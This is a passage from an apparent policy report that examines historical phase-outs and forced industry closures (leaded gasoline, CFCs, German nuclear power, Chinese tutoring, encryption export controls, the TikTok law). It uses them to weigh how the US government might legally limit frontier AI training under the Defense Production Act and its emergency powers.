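| 1974 | none | 2,500 | 0 | 1,900 |
| 1975 | 1.7 | 1,700 | 800 | 1,900 |
| 1976 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| 1977 | 0.9 | 900 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| 1978 | 0.6 | 600 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Total | | 6,900 | 5,600 | 9,500 |

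The schedule cuts the supplier's losses over five years by about two-fifths. It also gives the company a year's notice before any losses begin, so it can stop replacing old equipment and move staff to other work. The drawback for the public is 3,900 more tons of lead in gasoline. In practice the supplier had even longer, because the lawsuit delayed the timetable. EPA later wrote that the program aimed for 0.5 grams by 1980 at large refineries and by 1982 at small ones.

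The early U.S. limits on lead in gasoline let a refinery average its leaded and unleaded fuel, so as it sold more unleaded, it could put more lead into each leaded gallon. Unleaded sales were bound to grow because most new cars from 1975 on had catalytic converters, which leaded gasoline ruins. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency ended this averaging and set a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon.

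Refiners did not fight to repeal the lead limits, although the Reagan administration had come into office promising to relax such rules. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the lead program, explains that the public strongly opposed deregulation, and that refiners that had already paid for equipment to make unleaded gasoline did not want competitors to escape the same expense. Trading in lead credits let many small refineries that could not afford the equipment comply. For example, if the limit was 1.1 grams of lead per gallon and one refinery made 10 million leaded gallons with 0.8 grams each, it used 3 million grams less than it was allowed. It could sell that allowance to a small refinery, which could then make 10 million gallons with 1.4 grams each, keeping the average for the two at 1.1 grams. Some small refiners sued anyway, and in 1983 a court upheld only part of the rules that applied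 to them.

The EPA made its deepest cut to the limit on lead in gasoline in two steps, to 0.5 grams per gallon on July 1, 1985, and to 0.1 grams on January 1, 1986. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, reported the agency's estimate that this would spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986. Refineries could also bank credits by cutting lead early, then use them after the limit fell. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, found that banking sped up the reduction and that the trading system saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

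Drivers could evade the policy by putting cheaper leaded gasoline into cars built for unleaded, which was one reason for the lower limit on lead. In the Federal Register (1996), EPA credited the program's success to aggressive enforcement as well as trading. According to EPA, lead use in gasoline fell from about 200,000 tons in 1973 to less than 2,000 tons in 1995. A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

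Many refiners turned to methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE) as a replacement, which raised octane and reduced smog. But by the end of the 1990s, the additive had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country (McGarity, *MTBE*, 2019).

### Chlorofluorocarbons

DuPont, which had gone to court to defend leaded gasoline, was also the world's largest maker of CFCs, with more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont replied that the science was uncertain and that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

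Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace how DuPont changed its mind about CFC regulation. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced it would remove CFCs from its spray cans. Other companies followed, and federal agencies then banned most CFC aerosols. European governments did not ban them, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize an industry lobby against them. It soon stopped funding research into substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while they could still buy CFCs.

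British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer, and its managers expected strict American regulation. DuPont endorsed an international limit in September 1986. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, less than a week after a scientific panel found that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere.

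DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered too, and the evidence seems to support them. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few other companies had the skill and capital to make them. But DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s and had shelved them, so it took the prospect of regulation to make them profitable. DuPont also insisted that the treaty give European producers no advantage.

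In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve CFC production from its 1986 level by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 the United States moved its own deadline up to December 31, 1995, according to the Clinton White House. Developing countries had until 2010 to end production and received money to help them do so.

EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* dates the American system of tradable allowances to August 1988. Each company needed allowances to make or import CFCs, and the agency issued fewer as the limit fell. It gave them out by past market share, so existing producers did not have to buy their initial allowances. A company that could cut production cheaply could sell its spare allowances. Resources for the Future's *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric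 Ozone Depletion* explains that regulators counted production and imports because these were easier to monitor than emissions.

Because a shrinking supply pushes prices up, companies given free allowances would have made extra money from the rule meant to restrain them. Congress captured some of that money with an excise tax. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research and advocacy group, puts the tax at $1.37 a pound in 1990, about twice the price of the product. The rate rose to $3.10 by 1995. According to Hoerner, in *Tax Tools for Protecting the Atmosphere*, the tax helped cut production well beyond what the treaty required.

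American production ended on schedule at the end of 1995, apart from a few exempt uses. A black market thrived because factories in developing countries could still make CFCs legally and the American tax made smuggling profitable. DuPont's plans only partly succeeded. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute because it too damaged the ozone layer, though less severely.

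### How well frontier AI fits the pattern

All three industries had few producers at some point in the supply chain. There were 16 match factories and fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. Refineries were more numerous, but only four companies supplied them with lead additives. Similarly, a handful of American companies train the most capable AI models, but those companies would have more to lose. DuPont could give up CFCs because they were one barely profitable product among many, and refiners went on selling gasoline. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fall back on, and much of their value to investors depends on models they have not yet built.

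Regulators could also measure what they wanted to reduce. A chemist could test a match for white phosphorus or measure the grams of lead in a gallon of gasoline. CFC production was a good stand-in for emissions because most of what companies made eventually escaped into the air. A pound of CFCs also did the same damage in 1990 as in 1975. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computation used in training, but it is a looser measure of danger because better methods let developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computation.

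Gradual cuts are also harder to justify for AI. Removing half the lead from gasoline prevented roughly half the harm, so each cut was worth making even if no others followed. If the main fear is that one training run could produce a model nobody can control, halving the number of runs would leave much of the danger in place. A government could instead freeze the size of training runs immediately and phase in the financial changes, for example by giving companies several years to wind down contracts for data centers they no longer need.

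The hardest condition to meet may be having a substitute. For AI, the substitute might be the models companies have already released, along with systems built for a single purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Most customers want help with particular tasks, such as writing software, and current models already do many of them. A company that could not train a larger model could still sell its existing ones. It might even make more money for a while, because neither it nor its competitors would have to pay for the next training run.

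DuPont shelved its alternatives to CFCs, and a match company withdrew its safe match, because neither could sell a more expensive product while the dangerous one remained legal. The small market for narrower AI systems today is therefore weak evidence that customers could not manage with them, since a legal limit might create the demand.

Safe matches lit a fire just as well as poisonous ones, because the toxicity had nothing to do with what customers wanted. With general-purpose AI, the abilities customers pay for are often the ones that make a model dangerous. A model that can find and fix flaws in software can also help someone attack it. Existing models can replace a future model for the work people do now, but not for work that only the future model could do, and investors expect much of their profit from that new work. Narrow systems avoid some of this problem, but a company that wants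 one assistant for all its office work would find a collection of them a poor replacement.

A limit on training could also repeat the MTBE mistake. Companies would probably spend the money they saved on getting more out of existing models, by connecting them to more tools or letting them work longer on each task. Some of the risk would return in a form the law did not cover, much as phossy jaw returned in the fireworks industry.

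Finally, companies in all three industries wanted the rules to bind their competitors. A federal law could do this for American AI companies, though it would have to account for some being further ahead than others. A freeze would protect the leader's position, so its competitors would object, as the independent match companies did when only Diamond held the patent. Congress might have to ask the leader for a concession like Diamond's, such as licensing its best existing model on equal terms.

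Foreign competitors are a bigger problem. Congress could stop poisonous matches at the ports, and it required foreign governments to certify the matches they sent. Customs officers cannot stop a Chinese model that anyone can download, though a law could still forbid American companies to use it. The aerosol ban shows that a country can move first and that its companies may then press for international rules to recover what they have lost. But DuPont took about ten years to do so, and in the meantime it had lost only sales. AI companies would fear falling permanently behind China, and the government might share that fear, so the companies would be more likely to spend those years trying to get the law repealed.

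## Forced closures of private industries, and two laws that failed to bind

Match manufacturers and DuPont came to support the rules that ended part of their business, because each had another product to sell. Germany's nuclear utilities and China's tutoring companies fought or feared the rules against them, but their governments closed both industries anyway. The United States had less success with two measures that stopped short of closure. Through the 1990s it tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country, and in 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

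### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany decided twice to give up nuclear power. A 2002 law banned new plants and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still generate, enough for an average life of 32 years, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, by the federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE). The law set no closing dates, and a company could transfer an old plant's allowance to a newer one. In December 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years.

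Three months later, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within three days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium, and it took Germany's oldest reactors off the grid. Parliament voted for a permanent exit on June 30, 2011. The law took effect on August 6. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors immediately, cancelled the 2010 extension and set a closing date for each of the others, the last at the end of 2022. The 17 reactors had produced about a quarter of Germany's electricity.

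The moratorium was legally weaker than the law that followed it. The utility RWE had shut its Biblis plant on the orders of the state of Hesse, and in 2013 a Hessian court ruled the order unlawful, partly because officials had not heard the company first. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of parliament's law in its judgment of December 6, 2016, which the court summarizes in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016).

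The court first considered whether Germany had expropriated the reactors, which would have meant owing compensation. The judges held that expropriation requires the state to acquire the property for itself or for someone else. Germany had acquired nothing, so the law only limited how the owners could use what they still owned. Such a limit has to be proportionate, but the judges gave parliament unusually wide discretion over nuclear plants because of their importance to the public. They also let parliament respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors. Parliament could give some weight to the change in how the public saw the risk.

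Most of the companies' loss was therefore not compensated. Parliament could take back the 12-year extension because it had granted the extra electricity as a matter of policy, and the companies had barely begun to adapt to it. The court found only two violations. The first was that RWE and Vattenfall, a Swedish utility, could no longer generate all the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them in exchange for accepting the original exit. The second concerned investments that companies made in their plants between December 8, 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. During that period, the companies were entitled to rely on the extension.

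Germany took more than four years to settle compensation for its nuclear phaseout. A 2018 law provided up to €1 billion, but the Federal Constitutional Court found that it had never entered into force and that parliament still owed the companies a remedy, according to the court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020). In March 2021 the government agreed to pay Vattenfall €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. It paid €33.22 per megawatt-hour for lost electricity, or about €365 million for a year's output from a large reactor, which produces about 11 million megawatt-hours. The German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* gives the total as about €2.428 billion, in return for which the companies dropped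 every case and promised not to bring more.

Vattenfall filed one of those cases outside the German courts in 2012, at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that hears foreign investors' claims against governments. It asked for €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, so it settled for about 30 percent of its claim. Germany spent at least €21.7 million on its defense, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government’s nuclear phase-out*. The tribunal closed the case in November 2021, as ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) records.

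Vattenfall, the most persistent litigant, is wholly owned by the Swedish state. German public bodies normally cannot claim a constitutional right to property against their own government, so EnBW, which is mostly owned by a German state and local authorities, made no constitutional complaint. The constitutional court let Vattenfall complain because a foreign state has no way to defend its interests inside the German government.

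None of this litigation kept a reactor open. The last three closed on April 15, 2023, three and a half months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy shortage. According to *It is official*, from the Warsaw research institute OSW, that delay was the government's only adjustment after months of argument within the coalition.

### China's ban on for-profit tutoring

China acted faster against its private tutoring industry and paid the companies no compensation. On July 24, 2021, the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, published an order on tutoring in school subjects for children in the nine years of compulsory education. The order required existing tutoring companies to become non-profit organizations and barred local governments from approving new ones. The companies could not raise money on the stock market, take foreign investment, or teach school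 subjects on weekends, on public holidays or during school vacations, when they did most of their business. The government said it wanted to relieve children of overwork and parents of expense. It was also worried about the falling birth rate, which many people blamed partly on the cost of education.

A draft leaked the day before. In New York, two of the largest companies, TAL Education and New Oriental, saw their shares fall in a day by about 70 percent and by more than half, respectively. New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, wrote the following January that the company had lost 90 percent of its market value and 80 percent of its revenue in 2021. It had dismissed 60,000 people and spent nearly 20 billion yuan, about $3 billion, on refunds, severance pay and broken leases. By February 2022 the education ministry counted 9,728 tutoring centers, down from about 124,000.

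The owners had almost no remedy. Chinese courts do not hear direct challenges to general policy orders, let alone to those from the party. Foreign shareholders' position was even weaker, because they had bought shares in Cayman Islands companies that held contracts with the Chinese schools but did not own them. Some American investors sued the companies for failing to warn them, but the lawsuits could only move the loss from one private party to another. New Oriental recovered by selling farm produce on live video, with its former teachers as presenters.

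The order did not change the entrance examinations that decide which high school and university a child attends, so parents still wanted lessons. Tutors began to teach in private homes, and some posed as housekeepers or nannies. The education ministry explicitly banned these disguises in September 2021, and two years later it introduced fines of up to 100,000 yuan for unlicensed tutoring. One-to-one lessons cost more than classes, so many families who kept hiring tutors paid more than before. By 2024 officials seem to have become more tolerant, as the government looked for ways to create jobs and raise consumer spending. Because a tutor needs little more than a room and a pupil, the ban only partly reduced tutoring, although it destroyed the large companies within months.

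### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a license from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to stop other countries from getting the strongest products.

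The main limit was on key length. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

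The weaker version soon became hard to sell, because the 40-bit limit that had given foreign customers modest protection in 1992 gave them almost none a few years later. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days on borrowed computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so a comparable search at Goldberg's pace would have taken about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a purpose-built machine that cost under $250,000.

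Foreign companies could meet the demand that American companies had to turn away. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of the products used strong encryption. That year RSA Data Security, a leading American supplier, opened an Australian subsidiary, where programmers wrote software that the company could not export from California. Software companies took these examples to Congress, where more than 250 members of the House signed on to a bill to relax the export controls.

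People with nothing to sell did as much damage to the policy. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a strong encryption program called PGP and gave it away. Copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the matter in January 1996. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, supporters later exported the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. Courts had also begun to rule that source code was speech.

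The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery," a way for the authorities to obtain a copy of the encryption key. Foreign customers had little interest in products whose keys the American government might obtain. In September 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other industries. A rule of January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review, and another that October further reduced the delay for exports to close allies.

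For most of the decade, the controls did keep strong encryption out of the ordinary software that most foreigners used, which may have been the National Security Agency's main aim. They also left a security flaw that lasted for years. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, including browsers and websites used by Americans, whom the limits had never covered.

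### TikTok

American efforts to separate TikTok from its Chinese owner, ByteDance, began in August 2020. President Trump first tried to prohibit dealings with the company under an emergency powers statute, but federal courts blocked him because the statute did not give him that power. He also ordered ByteDance to sell. The Biden administration then negotiated over safeguards for two years and decided ByteDance's offer was inadequate.

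In April 2024 Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the law gave ByteDance 270 days, until January 19, 2025, to sell the app's American operations. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. If ByteDance missed the deadline, American companies could not distribute, update or host the app. The penalty for violations was up to $5,000 per American user, so with 170 million users, an app store that ignored the law could in theory be fined $850 billion.

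This design meant that the government did not have to control ByteDance, because Apple, Google and Oracle were within reach of American courts. The law also survived its main legal test quickly. The Supreme Court took the case on December 18, 2024, heard it on January 10 and ruled on January 17 that the law did not violate freedom of speech, in a 9–0 vote recorded in SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The next evening TikTok stopped working in the United States, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores.

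TikTok was back within about 14 hours, after President-elect Trump promised not to enforce the law. He signed an order to that effect on January 20 and further orders in April, June and September, according to the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. But Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February 13, when they had assurances from the attorney general, Pam Bondi.

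Bondi's letters became public that summer. In them, the Justice Department told companies that it was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them. Bondi argued that Congress could not have meant the law to limit the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs, and that Trump had found that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with those powers. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, called this a veto after the fact in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*. He pointed out that Congress had allowed a single 90-day extension and had left no room for interpretation. He also thought the companies had taken a risk, because a later administration would probably not be bound by the letters. But Congress had authorized only the attorney general to enforce the law, so hardly anyone else could enforce it while Bondi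 declined to.

The TikTok deal closed on January 22, 2026, a year and three days after the statutory deadline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together own 45 percent of the new company. Existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance itself holds just under 20 percent. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think TikTok earns from American advertising in a year. ByteDance gave up majority ownership at a low price, though the price was low partly because ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping businesses.

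ByteDance also kept the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses to the new company. Congress had ruled out any "operational relationship" between the two, including cooperation on that algorithm. Trump determined that the deal met the requirement because the new company would retrain the algorithm on American data and Oracle would monitor it. In a letter to the new company, Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had opposed the law as unworkable, called the license exactly the kind of tie that Congress had tried to cut. He also cited Oracle's earlier estimate that reviewing TikTok's two billion lines of code would take three years. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, noted that the arrangement closely resembled one ByteDance had proposed years before. By July 2026 government lawyers had concluded that federal officials could use the app again,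 according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

### The four cases compared

| Measure | Who had to obey | Paid to owners | Time taken | Evidence that it held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear exit | Four utilities with licensed reactors | €2.428 billion | Nearly 12 years from the law to the last closure | Reactors stopped on or near their dates |
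| Chinese tutoring ban | Registered tutoring companies | Nothing | Months | Centers closed, but lessons moved into homes |
| Encryption controls | American exporters | Nothing | Largely abandoned by 2000 | Foreign products, free copies, broken keys |
| TikTok law | App stores and hosting companies | Nothing | A year past the deadline | Five delays, letters of immunity, a licensed algorithm |

Owners' lawsuits did less harm to these measures than one would expect from the argument about private ownership. They raised the cost of the German exit without slowing it, and RWE won its case over Biblis only after parliament had closed the plant by law. ByteDance lost its challenge to the 2024 law. Courts blocked only one of these orders before it took effect, Trump's 2020 prohibition on dealings with TikTok, which he lacked the legal power to impose. Private owners may have had more influence through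 politics. Software companies won over much of Congress, and Rozenshtein hinted that a campaign donor with a large stake in ByteDance might have contributed to Trump's leniency, though he offered no proof.

A large training run needs a building full of chips and as much electricity as a town, and few companies can afford one. In this respect, frontier AI is more like a nuclear reactor than tutoring in a living room. Once a company releases a model's weights, however, the model is as easy to copy as PGP was. An American limit on training might therefore hold at home while foreign developers supplied the market, as foreign encryption companies did. Those developers would find it much harder to catch up than the encryption companies did, because training a frontier model costs far more than writing strong encryption, which a few good programmers could do.

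German and Chinese officials also knew which businesses to target, because every reactor had an operating license and every legal tutoring center was registered. The government only had to withdraw or change a permission. American AI developers need no license to train a model. Congress could get around this by following the TikTok law and forbidding cloud companies to host training runs above a certain size. The events of January 2025 suggest that large companies obey such a rule at once when they expect the penalty to be enforced. Such a rule would work less well against Google, which trains models in its own data centers, so the law would have to cover developers directly as well.

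The German ruling shows why early warnings matter, even though American courts apply different rules on compensation. Germany had to pay for investments it had encouraged, and that encouragement ended with the ministry's notice in March 2011. If a government urges companies to build data centers and later limits training, its encouragement strengthens their claim to compensation. It can weaken that claim by warning them early that limits are possible. The warning costs nothing, and the government can give it before passing any law.

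A limit on training might provoke less user protest than there was over TikTok, because existing chatbots would keep running. The greater danger is that a president changes his mind. The TikTok law depended on one official's willingness to enforce it and on the president's judgment of what counted as a sale, and an AI law designed the same way could fail the same way.

None of the four measures closed an industry that the government responsible considered central to military rivalry. Germany could replace its reactors with other power plants and imports, and closing tutoring centers did not weaken China against any rival. The American encryption controls of the 1990s were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, so the American military kept its own. The security argument favored enforcing the TikTok law, but the president still set it aside for the sake of a popular app and a deal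 with Beijing. If a law halted frontier AI development, part of the security establishment would ask the president to set it aside, arguing that China had not stopped.

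## Production, emergency and purchasing powers of the US executive

The TikTok law gave the president a rule to enforce, although it depended on his willingness to enforce it. No federal statute limits the training of AI models, so a president who wanted to slow it without waiting for Congress would have to use a law written for another purpose. His office alone would not give him the authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. Apart from export licensing, the main options are the Defense Production Act (DPA), two national emergency statutes, and the government's freedom to choose what it buys.

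### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA began in 1950 with seven parts, called titles. Congress dropped four of them in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president therefore cannot use the act to take over a data center. Of the three titles that remain, Title I lets a president give a company orders about its work. Title III lets the government offer companies loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes a power to demand information, which President Biden used to make AI developers report on their training runs.

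Under Title I's priorities power, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. Under the allocations power, he can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks right. To use either power, he only has to judge it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," and Congress has repeatedly widened the meaning of national defense. Official guidance extends both powers to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. The Institute for Law & AI points out that people who worry about frontier AI expect it to bring risks of all four kinds. A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

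The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The research service applies this condition to all of Title I, but the statute attaches it only to controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order to a single company would therefore probably not need the finding, but rationing chips across the industry would.

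Congress has to renew most of the DPA regularly, but it let the act expire on September 30, 2025. A law passed that November revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026. As of the start of December 2026, the latest extension was one sentence in a stopgap budget, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), which kept the act in force until December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the budget by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that it became law the day after the House vote.

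According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse in the Defense Production Act (DPA), although existing ones continue. A DPA-based limit on AI training could therefore lose its legal basis whenever Congress missed a deadline to renew the act. A House bill, which the responsible committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the act to 2031 but let the president use the priorities power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies quite freely, so this condition might restrict them less than it seems to.

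### Whether a production law can restrain

Recent presidents have nearly always used the DPA to increase supply. During the pandemic, priority orders sped up the production of masks, ventilators and vaccine materials. President Trump used the act in June 2026 to raise weapons production after a conflict with Iran depleted American stocks, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In October he offered up to $150 million under Title III to expand oil refining, storage and transport, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

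When President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their work, opponents objected that the act was about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI found this objection legally dubious, but it would be much stronger against an order to stop training than it was against a demand for information.

The government could reply that officials have long used the allocations power to stop private activity. Congress took the power's wording almost unchanged from a 1942 wartime statute. In October of that year, the War Production Board closed most of the country's gold mines so that miners and equipment would move to more useful metals. During the Korean War, officials used the DPA itself to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian manufacturers. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power to issue a rule forbidding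 companies to export certain masks and gloves without its approval, which the Institute for Law & AI overlooks when it counts no uses since the Cold War.

The Commerce Department's regulations also provide for orders that restrict what a company does. A "set-aside" requires a company to reserve capacity for government orders, an "allotment" caps how much of something it may devote to a given use, and a "directive" can bar it from an activity.

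In all of these cases, though, officials stopped one activity to free scarce resources for another they wanted more. They wanted the gold miners to dig copper and the masks to go to American hospitals. A president who halted a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous would have no other use in mind for the chips. He could claim that the military needed them, but a court might ask him to identify the military use.

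The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways the government could use Title I as a partial licensing system. It could allocate chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order companies that did not to put other work ahead of frontier models. The institute calls either step "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thinks it unlikely.

The most likely legal objection is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording from Congress before they let the executive claim a power of vast economic importance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers the government's right to priority in buying an existing product well established, but expects demands to be harder to defend the less they resemble that. By that reasoning, a ban on making a product that does not yet exist would be among the hardest orders to defend.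 He also cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who suspects that government lawyers added the act's broad wording on allocations without anyone noticing. Rozenshtein still thinks this wording arguably favors the government in a dispute over the terms on which a company supplies its services.

### Reserving part of a company's computing capacity

A president might try to avoid these objections by ordering a company to do other work, which would slow its frontier development as a side effect. Suppose a developer has one million chips and uses 500,000 to serve customers, 200,000 for research experiments and 300,000 for a four-month frontier training run. These numbers are invented because companies do not usually publish such a breakdown. The Commerce Department then orders the developer to set aside 400,000 chips to search government software for security flaws.

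By default, a company may reject a priority order for "a service not performed." OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models but do not rent out chips, so they could reject an order to rent chips. The government would do better to order the use of a model, or to send an order for chips to the cloud companies that supply them.

The training run needs 300,000 chips for four months, or 1.2 million chip-months of work. If half as many chips would take eight months, the length of the run depends on what the company decides to cut.

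| Company's choice | Chips for the run | Chips for experiments | Chips for customers | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 300,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 4 months |
| Protect the run | 300,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 4 months |
| Cut everything by 40 percent | 180,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 | 6.7 months |
| Protect customers | 60,000 | 40,000 | 500,000 | 20 months |

The same order could delay the new model by 16 months or not at all, depending on how the company divides its remaining chips. A company racing its competitors would probably put the training run ahead of its customers, though it could not turn customers away for long without losing the income that pays for the chips. The government can be sure of a delay only if it leaves fewer chips than the run needs, which in this example means reserving more than 70 percent. If it reserved 85 percent, 150,000 chips would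 remain, and the run would take at least eight months even if the company cut off every customer. The company could still shorten the delay by renting chips elsewhere.

If the company protected the training run, it would have to serve far fewer customers and halve its experiments. Researchers use experiments to find the methods for later models, so the order might slow the next generation of models more than the current one. The order would not affect models already released, research that needs few chips, or any competitor without a similar order.

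The government would also have to pay for what it ordered. At $2 per chip per hour, 400,000 chips would cost about $584 million a month, or $7 billion a year. Since fiscal year 2020, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for all DPA activities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company could spend the government's payments on new data centers, which would speed up its next training run.

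An allotment would restrain training much more effectively. If the Commerce Department limited any one training run to 100,000 chips, this run would take a year whatever else the company did. But a DPA order's legal basis becomes weaker the more directly it slows training, and in this case the government could no longer say that it needed the other chips for defense work.

### Emergency powers over foreign dealings and communications

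The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the usual basis for American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

The executive has already used its emergency powers on AI. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. A president could probably go further and forbid those customers to train such models on American clouds. That would stop training runs as well as sales, but only runs by foreign customers.

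To restrict an American developer's own training run, the government would have to find a foreign interest in it. Several leading developers have taken money from investors in the Gulf states, and officials read "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld a freeze on an Illinois charity's assets because the money was meant to benefit foreigners. But a court could easily distinguish that case, because a foreign minority shareholder owns part of a company and has no direct claim on its chips.

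IEEPA also exempts the exchange of information, which is partly why judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. An AI developer would argue that this exemption covers a chatbot's answers, and perhaps published model weights. The argument would be weaker against a limit on training, because an unfinished training run has produced nothing to exchange.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed on most of the world under IEEPA, holding that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. A president therefore could not use the act to discourage large training runs by taxing them. The ruling did not affect the act's express power to block or prohibit foreign transactions. Rozenshtein cites the ruling as a recent use of the major questions doctrine. Its main importance for AI is probably as a warning that a president who used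 a law on foreign dealings to halt domestic research would risk a similar ruling.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 seems more drastic, because it lets the president close radio stations or put them under government control. The president must first proclaim that there is a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, and the government must pay the owners of any station it uses. President Roosevelt used the section to control radio after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and President Truman used it in 1951 for a plan to keep Soviet bombers from navigating by American broadcasts. No president has used it against the internet.

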